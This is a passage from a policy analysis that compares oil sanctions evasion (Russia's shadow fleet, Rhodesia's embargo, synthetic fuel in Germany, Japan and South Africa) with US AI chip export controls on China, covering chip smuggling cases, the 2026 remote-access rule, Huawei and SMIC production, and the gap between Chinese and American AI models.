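KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) puts Russia's seaborne oil exports in October 2026 at about 5.4 million barrels a day, 6.2% less than a year earlier. Shadow tankers carried 3.6 million of those barrels. Some government had already sanctioned most of these tankers, so sanctions evidently do not stop a tanker from sailing. According to *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden 2026), sanctioned shadow tankers moved 60% of Russia's seaborne oil that month, while ships with owners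 or insurers in the countries that set the price cap moved 37%.

Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuels in October, 14% more than in September and the most since December 2022. The volume it exported barely changed, and nearly all the extra money came from higher world prices. Those prices would have raised Russia's income even if evasion had stayed the same, so the increase doesn't show that enforcement collapsed. Dividing Wickenden's figure for seaborne revenue by KSE Institute's figure for volume gives an average of about €81 a barrel, though the two organisations count somewhat differently.

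A better measure of the cap's weakness is what Russia would have earned at the same world price under stricter rules. Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced cap of $30 a barrel would have cut October's seaborne oil revenue by 25%, or €3.4 billion. That is about what Russia would lose if it had to sell 37% of its oil for $30 and could sell the rest at the market price, so Wickenden seems to assume that even a strict cap would apply only to oil carried on ships that use Western services.

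The shadow fleet has also become less secretive. At the end of October 2025, 112 of its tankers were sailing under false flags, claiming a registration they did not have. A year later, only 40 were. Over the same period, the share of the fleet's oil carried under the Russian flag rose from 6% to 47%. Pressure on other countries' ship registries had made false and borrowed flags harder to use, so owners moved to Russia's registry, which the West could not pressure.

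Some Russian oil still reaches the countries that banned it, as products refined elsewhere. Refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that use Russian crude sold €1.6 billion of oil products to sanctioning countries in October. Renting chips abroad creates a similar problem for the United States, because Chinese companies can use the chips' output without importing the chips.

### Smuggling cases and estimates

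Nvidia is the only source of its chips, so smugglers have no independent supply comparable to a Russian-owned oilfield, and someone must first buy the chips from a legitimate seller. Typically, a company outside China orders servers, falsely states who will use them, and ships them to China.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the final users of servers worth about $390 million. On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. On the same day President Trump approved H200 sales to China.

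In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case, charging three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as a front for Chinese customers, and that servers worth $510 million reached China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also alleged that the conspirators had set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

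Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators discovered, so they give a minimum for the amount of smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used press reports and other public evidence to estimate the total in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

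The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people in the trade, and reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Sellers were asking about $490,000 for a server with eight B200 chips, or roughly $61,000 a chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, or about 65,000 over a full year at the same rate. That is less than half of Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate, but the newspaper counted only the trade it could document.

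Converting either figure into a leakage rate requires an estimate of how many chips China would have bought under free trade. The applications to export 3.4 million AI chips to China under the H200 policy give a rough idea of demand. Smuggling 140,000 chips would be about 4% of that number, and 400,000 would be about 12%. Demand was probably lower in 2024, which would make the true share higher. In the illustrative case of a sender whose compute grows 2.5 times a year, 10% leakage shortened the target's delay from 22 months to 17. Smuggling on the scale of these estimates would therefore weaken the controls but not defeat them.

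### The Megaspeed case

The Singapore company Megaspeed buys Nvidia chips, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents out the computing power, including to Chinese companies. US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. No court has ruled on the allegation, and Megaspeed denies it.

*US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, reports that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and federal agents visited the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The case became a public scandal in autumn 2026, and Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

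Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At $50,000 a chip, that would be 240,000 chips, more than Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Nobody has shown publicly how many, if any, left the data centres where they were supposed to be. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that the company kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia had cut it off. If that is right, someone other than Nvidia must have sold it the chips.

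Megaspeed's defence has changed in tone. In December 2025 the company maintained that six months of inspections by American officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia described the claims as "thoroughly investigated and debunked". In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to count all its chips and review its compliance, as The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. Matching serial numbers to sales records could show whether the chips were still in place, but investigators would want to check the count because Megaspeed, the suspect, had paid for it.

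On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, citing a significant risk that they were, or could become, involved in diverting chips. That standard is much lower than the one a criminal court would apply. One of the seven was Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc 2026) describes corporate records showing that Apex paid Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance in June 2024. Customs records show Megaspeed's first Nvidia imports within a week of the payment.

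A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the money was a deposit on rented computing power. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing. According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the New York Times has separately reported that another of the seven companies, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

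The payment and the Johor report are both consistent with an ordinary rental business, so they are weak evidence of smuggling. They do show how a Chinese company could finance the purchase of chips it was not allowed to buy. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the American and Singaporean investigations are continuing.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, American rules restricted where chips could go but limited their remote use much less strictly. A Chinese developer could send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on Nvidia chips there and download the result. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, complained that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. The House passed his bill to restrict remote access.

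Chinese firms became the main customers in the Southeast Asian market for rented compute, according to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. Renting had an advantage over smuggling because it gave them the newest chips with normal repairs and support, usually without breaking the law.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

To close this gap, the Commerce Department released the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November. The rule took effect three days later.

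The US Commerce Department considers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil likely routes for diverting advanced AI chips. Sellers now need an American licence to send the chips to any of these countries. Sales to buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller reports them. Amazon or Microsoft can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, but shipments to a Malaysian company need one.

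The other main part applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent is based there, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. Data centres have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

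The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Developers of frontier models use many thousands of chips. An operator can't stay below the limit by splitting chips between buildings, because linked data centres count as one, as Morrison Foerster explains. A licence is also necessary if a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold.

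Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". The department will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the rentals outright.

Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, are exempt. The exemption spares online shops and social media companies, but it will be difficult to enforce, because a customer can use the same chips to recommend videos and train a language model on the same day, and the data centre's owner may not be able to tell which the customer is doing.

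The rule's effect on past rentals is also unclear. In the rule, the department made claims about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster describes these claims as significant but contestable. If the department is right, some companies that thought they were renting out chips legally may have been breaking the law.

### Early effects and China's response

Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that its trade minister still told operators to comply within two days of the announcement. After the Entity List additions, the ministry also had operators told not to host or serve the seven companies.

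South Africa, by contrast, was willing to threaten Britain over Rhodesia, and Britain was not willing to punish South Africa. The United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor, and under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to American technology. Malaysia also has no stake comparable to South Africa's interest in a white-ruled neighbour.

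The rule has made lenders cautious. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion had run into delays, extra reviews or a lack of lenders, although none had reportedly been cancelled. A property consultant in Johor told the Straits Times that capital had "become more selective" but had not fled (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). An unnamed former project manager thought up to half the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never appear.

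These reactions come from the first two weeks and concern data centres that nobody has built yet. The existing rentals can continue until February. What happens then will depend on how many licences Washington grants, and it granted them generously for the H200.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. Both complaints are about losing rented chips from American companies, at a time when Beijing itself was keeping most H200s out of the mainland. Renting abroad may suit Beijing better than importing, since Chinese developers get computing power while Chinese chipmakers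 keep their home market.

### Whether chips are easier to police than oil

Chips are far easier to hide than oil. A server with eight Nvidia chips weighs about 140 kilograms. Prices vary with the model and the buyer, but at $400,000 a server is worth almost $2,900 a kilogram. A barrel of crude weighs about 136 kilograms, so at €81 a barrel it is worth around €0.60 a kilogram. The server is therefore worth roughly 4,000 times as much per kilogram, with a range of 3,000 to 5,000 times for server prices from $300,000 to $500,000.

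A tanker with a million barrels carries about 136,000 tonnes of oil, and satellites can follow it across an ocean. Servers worth as much as the oil would weigh about 33 tonnes and fit in a few lorries. Customs officers have little chance of finding them by searching cargo at random.

Other differences favour the enforcers.

| | Oil | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Original sellers | Producers in dozens of countries | Nvidia, with an estimated 90% of the market, and a few others |
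| Identifying the goods | Blending and refining obscure the origin | Each chip has a serial number |
| After delivery | Customers soon burn it | Chips run for years in buildings with a large power supply |
| Continuing support | None | Repairs, spare parts and software updates |
| Indirect supply | Fuel that a third country refines from banned crude | Computing power from a data centre abroad |

The small number of chipmakers helps enforcement most. Russia can sell oil without a Western company taking part, but every smuggled Nvidia chip was first sold by Nvidia. The company knows its direct customers and could refuse to supply those that can't account for earlier orders. That gives investigators a starting point they would never have when tracing a barrel of petrol in Rhodesia. However, this advantage shrinks with each resale, and Nvidia earns money on the original sale whether or not the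 chips are later smuggled.

Serial numbers are useful only if somebody checks them. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that smugglers expected inspectors to count the servers without testing them. In 2025 the Commerce Department had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, according to Grunewald and Fist. Some members of Congress want the department to track chips electronically, which would reduce the need for site visits.

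A large data centre is hard to conceal because it uses so much electricity. Even 760 H100s need about a megawatt with their cooling, and a cluster of 100,000 would use as much power as a small city. Outside China, that makes it fairly easy to find the sites worth inspecting. Inside China, American officials may be able to see that a big data centre exists, but they can't tell from its power supply whether it holds smuggled chips or Huawei's, which also use plenty of electricity. Smuggled chips may also be spread over many small sites, which would make them less useful for training a frontier model, but they could still run finished models for customers.

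Lack of access to Nvidia's support has limited the use of banned chips less than might be expected. In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen that repaired banned Nvidia chips. Skilled technicians can take parts from one broken server to fix another. Losing Nvidia's help probably matters more for the largest and newest systems because they are more complicated.

Rented compute is the easiest kind of leakage to stop, because the data centre's owner usually wants to buy more from Nvidia. Smuggled chips cannot be recovered once they reach China, so after that enforcement can only punish the people who sent them and deter others.

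Finding the supply route may not be the hardest part of enforcement. British officials knew how oil was reaching Rhodesia for most of the embargo, and better tracking would not have made them confront South Africa. Washington now has more power over the countries involved, but it has been slow to act, and the Treasury blames the Commerce Department for the delay. The department opened its Megaspeed inquiry in 2024 and put the company on the Entity List in November 2026. If chips did reach China in the meantime, they may already have done much of their most valuable work, since newer chips outperform them within a couple of years.

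## Making a substitute or managing with less

A country that can't outlast an embargo or get around it has to replace the missing good or use less of it. Germany, Japan and South Africa all tried to replace imported oil with oil made from coal, with very different results.

### How to make oil from coal

Coal and oil are both mostly carbon and hydrogen, but oil has about twice as much hydrogen for each carbon atom. To make petrol from coal, a plant has to break up coal's large molecules and add hydrogen. German chemists developed two ways to do this.

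Friedrich Bergius patented coal hydrogenation in 1913. A hydrogenation plant mixes powdered coal with heavy oil and heats the paste with hydrogen to over 400°C, at several hundred times normal air pressure. This turns the coal into a liquid that refiners can make into good petrol, including aviation petrol. The reactors need thick walls of special steel to withstand the pressure.

Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch found a gentler method in the 1920s. Steam and oxygen turn the coal into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and a catalyst, usually cobalt or iron, joins these gases into chains:

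n CO + (2n + 1) H₂ → CₙH₂ₙ₊₂ + n H₂O

Here n is the number of carbon atoms in the chain, about 8 for petrol and about 16 for diesel. The Fischer–Tropsch process needs much less pressure, but early plants made better diesel than petrol. With either process, a tonne of fuel took at least four tonnes of coal.

### Germany, Japan and South Africa

The chemical company IG Farben opened a large hydrogenation plant at Leuna in 1927, when many people expected the world to run short of oil. New oilfields then pushed prices down, and Leuna's petrol cost several times as much as imported petrol. In December 1933 the Nazi government rescued the project by guaranteeing a price that covered its costs plus a profit. From 1936 the government paid for a much larger programme to prepare for war.

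When Allied bombers began attacking Germany's synthetic fuel plants in May 1944, they were making 316,000 tons a month, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. That is roughly 85,000 barrels a day, more than Japan was consuming in the autumn of 1941. The plants supplied about half of Germany's oil and over nine-tenths of its aviation fuel. By September 1944 the bombing had cut their output to 17,000 tons a month.

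Japan adopted a plan in 1937 to make about 14 million barrels of synthetic oil a year by 1943, but made only about 1 million in 1943. Its chemists had made oil from coal in the laboratory, but the navy and its partners went almost straight to full-size plants without first running medium-sized ones to find the faults. They also struggled to get cobalt and high-pressure equipment, and competed with shipyards and arms factories for steel.

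In the autumn of 1941, Japanese planners considered synthetic oil as an alternative to war. They concluded that building the plants would take at least a million tons of steel and about three years. Japan's oil stocks would have lasted about 25 months at the reduced rate of use, so the country would have run out before finishing the plants.

South Africa started working on synthetic fuel long before anyone embargoed it. The government founded Sasol in 1950, and by 1955 Sasol was making fuel at a small plant that used German and American versions of the Fischer–Tropsch process. After oil prices jumped in 1973, the government decided to build a far bigger plant at Secunda. It ordered another in 1979, when it lost its main supplier of crude because of the revolution in Iran. The American company Fluor managed the construction, and the two new plants opened in 1980 and 1982.

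| | Germany | Japan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large plant | 1927 | Late 1930s | 1955 |
| Output, barrels a day | About 85,000 (early 1944) | About 3,000 (1943) | Over 100,000 (1980s) |
| Share of oil needs | About half | A few per cent | A third or more |
| Cost | Several times the price of imported petrol | Scarce steel, for little fuel | Roughly $6–7 billion for the two Secunda plants |
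| Access to technology | Invented it | German licences, limited equipment | Foreign designs, equipment and contractors |

South Africa still had to import most of its oil, often through middlemen who charged extra. In 1986 President P. W. Botha put the extra cost of oil between 1973 and 1984 at 22 billion rand, around 3% of the country's output in those years. He had little reason to exaggerate, since a high figure would have encouraged the embargo's supporters.

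The middlemen's charges alone probably don't account for Botha's total. If South Africa imported 300,000 barrels a day and overpaid by $5 a barrel, the embargo would have cost it about $550 million a year. Botha's total averages almost 2 billion rand a year, and a rand was worth more than a dollar for most of the period. He may have included the cost of stockpiling oil and building Sasol's plants.

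Coal was necessary for making synthetic fuel but not sufficient, since Japan and its empire had coal too. Germany and South Africa also had years to prepare, governments willing to pay far more than the market price, and a process that already worked at full scale. South Africa could buy the machinery abroad because the embargo covered oil but not the equipment for making a substitute. The United States, by contrast, is trying to deny China both advanced chips and the machines for making them.

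### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

Huawei, the telecommunications company, is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compares its output with Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute in the 2026 chips, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Leading chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
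| Low-precision calculations per second | 2 million billion | 13.5 million billion |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's output for 2026 comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. But China had at most about 3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei alone could add almost 30% to that in a year, close to the 30 units for every 100 in the illustrative compute example.

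Demand is well ahead of supply. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%. The AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of them in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware points out that it depends on the same factories as Huawei and also needs scarce memory.

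High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, just before the American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Memory is thus one part of the chip supply chain where a target has a reserve time, in this case about two years.

Huawei has stretched its supply by matching each chip to whatever memory it can get. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower, more common type of memory. These chips suit the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less movement of data. Another 430,000 are an older model, built with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or bought from smugglers. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese makers. The estimate for smuggled memory is speculative, since Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high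 revenue at two distributors.

If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028, even with fast growth at CXMT, China's main memory maker. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT announced mass production of a new generation of memory in September 2026. But the chips it unveiled were a slower type than high-bandwidth memory.

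### Making advanced chips on older machines

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy EUV machines, so it uses the older DUV ones. The wavelength of DUV light is too long to print the finest lines directly. SMIC instead prints lines 128 nanometres apart, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the originals, which leaves two lines for each one it printed. Repeating the process gives four lines for each original, 32 nanometres apart.

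In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made with N+3, SMIC's newest process. They found 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than on an older TSMC process that uses EUV. The process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits about twice as many into the same area. The extra steps SMIC needs without EUV also add cost and create more chances for the layers to be misaligned. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar chips.

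A further difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the yield:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × chip area in mm²)

A smaller share of large chips work, because a single defect can ruin a chip and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of chips of 800 square millimetres would. Huawei's 2025 AI chip used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 chip uses two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, 35% of the smaller pieces would work, compared with 18% of the larger ones.

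These figures depend on the assumed 70%, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expects yields on N+3 to be too low for the process to be viable for large AI chips. That seems too strong if Huawei is already making hundreds of thousands of them this way. A government that wants the chips badly enough can pay for the waste, as the German government did for Leuna's petrol.

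Wafer capacity may not be the main constraint on China's production of AI chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has also directed SMIC to license its two newest processes to a rival, Hua Hong, so sanctions on SMIC alone would now achieve less.

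China is much further behind in lithography machines. A Shanghai company delivered its first five advanced DUV machines in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Chipmakers are testing them on a generation of chips that was new about fifteen years ago. James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML.

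Scientists in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had not made working chips when Reuters reported on it, according to StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, TechSpot reports.

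In October 2026 a start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. Commercial machines need at least 250 watts to process enough wafers an hour. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), South Korean experts said that such announcements may be meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Experts also doubted that China would have a viable machine within ten years.

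ASML took 13 years to get from its first trial machines in 2006 to high-volume use in 2019. China already knows that the method works, as South Africa did with German chemistry, and it has engineers who have built the machines before. But it can't order the mirrors and lasers from ASML's suppliers, so large-scale production by 2030 looks optimistic.

### Limits on machines and limits on chips

When the United States blocks the sale of a lithography machine, China loses every chip that machine would have made over many years, rather than the one chip it loses when a chip sale is blocked. The effect on China's stock of compute takes longer to appear, because the machines already in Chinese factories keep working, but it grows with time.

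Export controls on finished chips give Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought a better product from Nvidia, while controls on ASML's chipmaking machines make it harder for them to serve those customers. For this reason, the technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued for tighter limits on machines and none on finished chips, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an early 2025 brief by the International Center for Law & Economics.

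Thompson's proposal would give China more compute now in exchange for a weaker Chinese chip industry later. It was more attractive when Chinese companies could buy whatever Washington allowed. Beijing now keeps out most of the H200s that Washington has licensed, so Huawei's home market is protected whatever the US does.

### Training with fewer and weaker chips

A developer short of chips can look for training methods that need less calculation. One is to build a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts that uses only a few of them on any given piece of text. Another is to store numbers less precisely, which saves memory and time, usually with little loss of accuracy.

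Tencent used both for its Hunyuan-Large model, released in November 2024. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) found from the published code and documentation that Tencent had trained the model on H20s, the weakened chips that American rules then allowed. The H20 calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has more memory, 96 gigabytes against the usual 80, so fewer chips can hold a large model.

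DeepSeek became the best-known example of managing with less in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1. It had worked around the slow connections between its H800 chips by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. Press reports put the cost of training at $5–6 million. ICLE notes objections that this figure left out research, staff and whatever DeepSeek had learned from other companies' models.

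Gupta and colleagues conclude that controls on hardware are futile. Their evidence better supports the view that the 2023 limits were too loose, since those limits allowed the H20. American developers can also use the same efficiency methods, many of which they or American universities invented. In the compute example, the target has 118 units after two years and needs 200 for some decisive capability. If a better method halves the requirement to 100, the target can meet it, but the sender could have met it at the start. Efficiency helps a follower reach a fixed goal sooner but does little to close the gap with the leader.

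DeepSeek's later experience shows how hard it is to give up Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its next reasoning model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. In September 2026, leading Chinese developers were still training mostly on Nvidia chips and using Chinese ones to run the finished models.

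Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei already sells a system of 384 and planned to ship one of 8,192 in late 2026. In the larger system, data moving between distant chips has to share narrower connections, so performance depends on keeping most of the traffic local. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well it does this. Bigger clusters help a developer use the chips it has, but they consume more electricity and don't increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

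A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This gives the developer good examples without paying for all the trial and error that produced them. Chip controls barely affect distillation, because it requires only access to the stronger model, which American companies sell to the public. But somebody has to build the stronger model first, so distillation is more useful for keeping up with the leading developers than for overtaking them.

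### The gap between Chinese and American models

Most estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The comparison is a fair guide because the best open models in 2026 are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. It isn't exact, because some Chinese companies also keep their best models closed, and American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

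Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen. The newsletter Interconnects gives a wider range of 6 to 18 months and notes that the gap has stayed fairly stable even though the open developers have far smaller budgets.

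The gap between Chinese and American models has nearly closed at least once before. SemiAnalysis scored DeepSeek's V3 at 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. American companies then pulled ahead again.

A lag of only a few months looks surprising when Nvidia produces about 25 times as much compute as Huawei. Part of the explanation is that China also uses Nvidia chips that companies bought legally, smuggled in or rent abroad, so the United States has perhaps three or four times as much total compute as China.

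The compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute can train with about as much as the leader used ten months ago (log 4 ÷ log 5 = 0.86 years). A developer with a third is about eight months behind. These figures assume that both sides use their chips equally well and devote the same share to training, but they are close to the gap on private tests. Distillation and published research could explain why the gap is smaller on the other measures.

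By the same arithmetic, a 25-fold difference would mean a two-year lag. If China came to depend on Huawei's chips alone, the gap in models should widen, though slowly, because the chips China already has will last for years.

A large gap in compute can also limit how much AI a country can use. Even if two countries have equally good models, one may be able to serve several times as many customers or run far more AI agents at once. According to ICLE, some supporters of the controls regard this as the policy's main benefit. Serving fewer customers also affects future training, because customers' payments buy the next generation of chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term gap as more a question of economics than of ability.

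### Did the controls cause China to make its own chips?

In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, argues that the controls "demonstrably accelerated" China's development of alternatives. He points to heavy state investment and to Chinese toolmakers that now compete with American ones abroad. The order of events gives a little evidence of how much the controls contributed, but measuring their effect would require knowing what China would have done without them.

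| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Beijing creates a national chip investment fund and publishes Made in China 2025, a plan to replace imported technology |
| 2016 | CXMT starts up |
| 2018 | Washington begins pressing the Netherlands to keep EUV machines from China |
| About 2019 | China's EUV programme begins |
| Late 2020 | American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC |
| By July 2022 | SMIC is selling 7-nanometre chips |
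| October 2022 | The United States imposes broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| 2025–26 | Beijing discourages purchases of the H20 and keeps out most H200s |

China wanted its own chip industry well before 2018, so American export controls didn't create that policy. SMIC also made 7-nanometre chips before the US broadened its controls in October 2022. But by then SMIC could no longer buy EUV machines and Huawei could no longer have its chips made by TSMC, so SMIC's progress doesn't prove that it would have done the same without American pressure.

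Huawei is the best evidence that the controls mattered. Until late 2020 it was one of TSMC's largest customers, and the only one for TSMC's first EUV process, according to Ahmad and Wagner. It had little reason to use a worse factory at home, but after losing TSMC it became a leading customer of SMIC, and it now coordinates much of the work on China's EUV machine. The Chinese government had the money and ambition long before the controls, but the controls made the country's most capable technology company a committed partner.

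South Africa's Sasol was making fuel before anyone tried to cut off the country's oil, but only the price shock and the loss of Iranian supplies led the government to build on a large scale.

Beijing's refusal of the H200 may show that China would eventually have pushed out Nvidia even without the controls, or that the controls taught Chinese leaders not to rely on an American supplier. Either way, lifting the controls now would probably not restore China's old dependence.

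### Delay or a new competitor

Lewis lists cases in which American export restrictions produced competitors. After Washington refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built cheaper ones and sold them widely. He lists mostly failures, though, and a small drone is much easier to copy than a lithography machine. He names military jet engines as an exception because the restrictions covered the knowledge needed to build them, and chipmaking is closer to jet engines in this respect.

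The controls may also have hurt the companies they were supposed to keep ahead. Triolo expects them to cripple American makers of chip equipment, because losing Chinese sales leaves them less to spend on research. So far, other customers have made up for much of the loss. SemiAnalysis, which ICLE quotes, found that the first two years of controls were among those companies' best ever.

Which of the two arguments is stronger depends largely on when AI becomes decisive, because China may have its own advanced chips in ten years, as ICLE points out. Evidence from late 2026 favours the case for delay until about 2030, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then, but it is a much weaker guide to the 2030s.

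Huawei is also not yet much of a competitor abroad. It is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, but it can't make enough chips for its customers at home.

### A fixed product and a moving one

Petrol from Sasol's first plant could run a car as well as imported petrol, and a plant that made good petrol in 1955 could still sell it thirty years later. Fuel did improve somewhat. During the Second World War, for example, American refineries made better aviation petrol than most German plants could. But fuel improved slowly enough for an expensive plant to stay useful for decades.

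Huawei has to match a product that keeps getting better. It expects to double the performance of its AI chips with each generation, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. Nvidia's B200 appeared in late 2024, and Huawei's first chip to come close to it should arrive in late 2028.

Huawei could close most of its memory gap with Nvidia and still be far behind in compute. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so its memory can support almost 200 times as much compute. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. Huawei would then still be about 100 times behind in the compute its memory can support.

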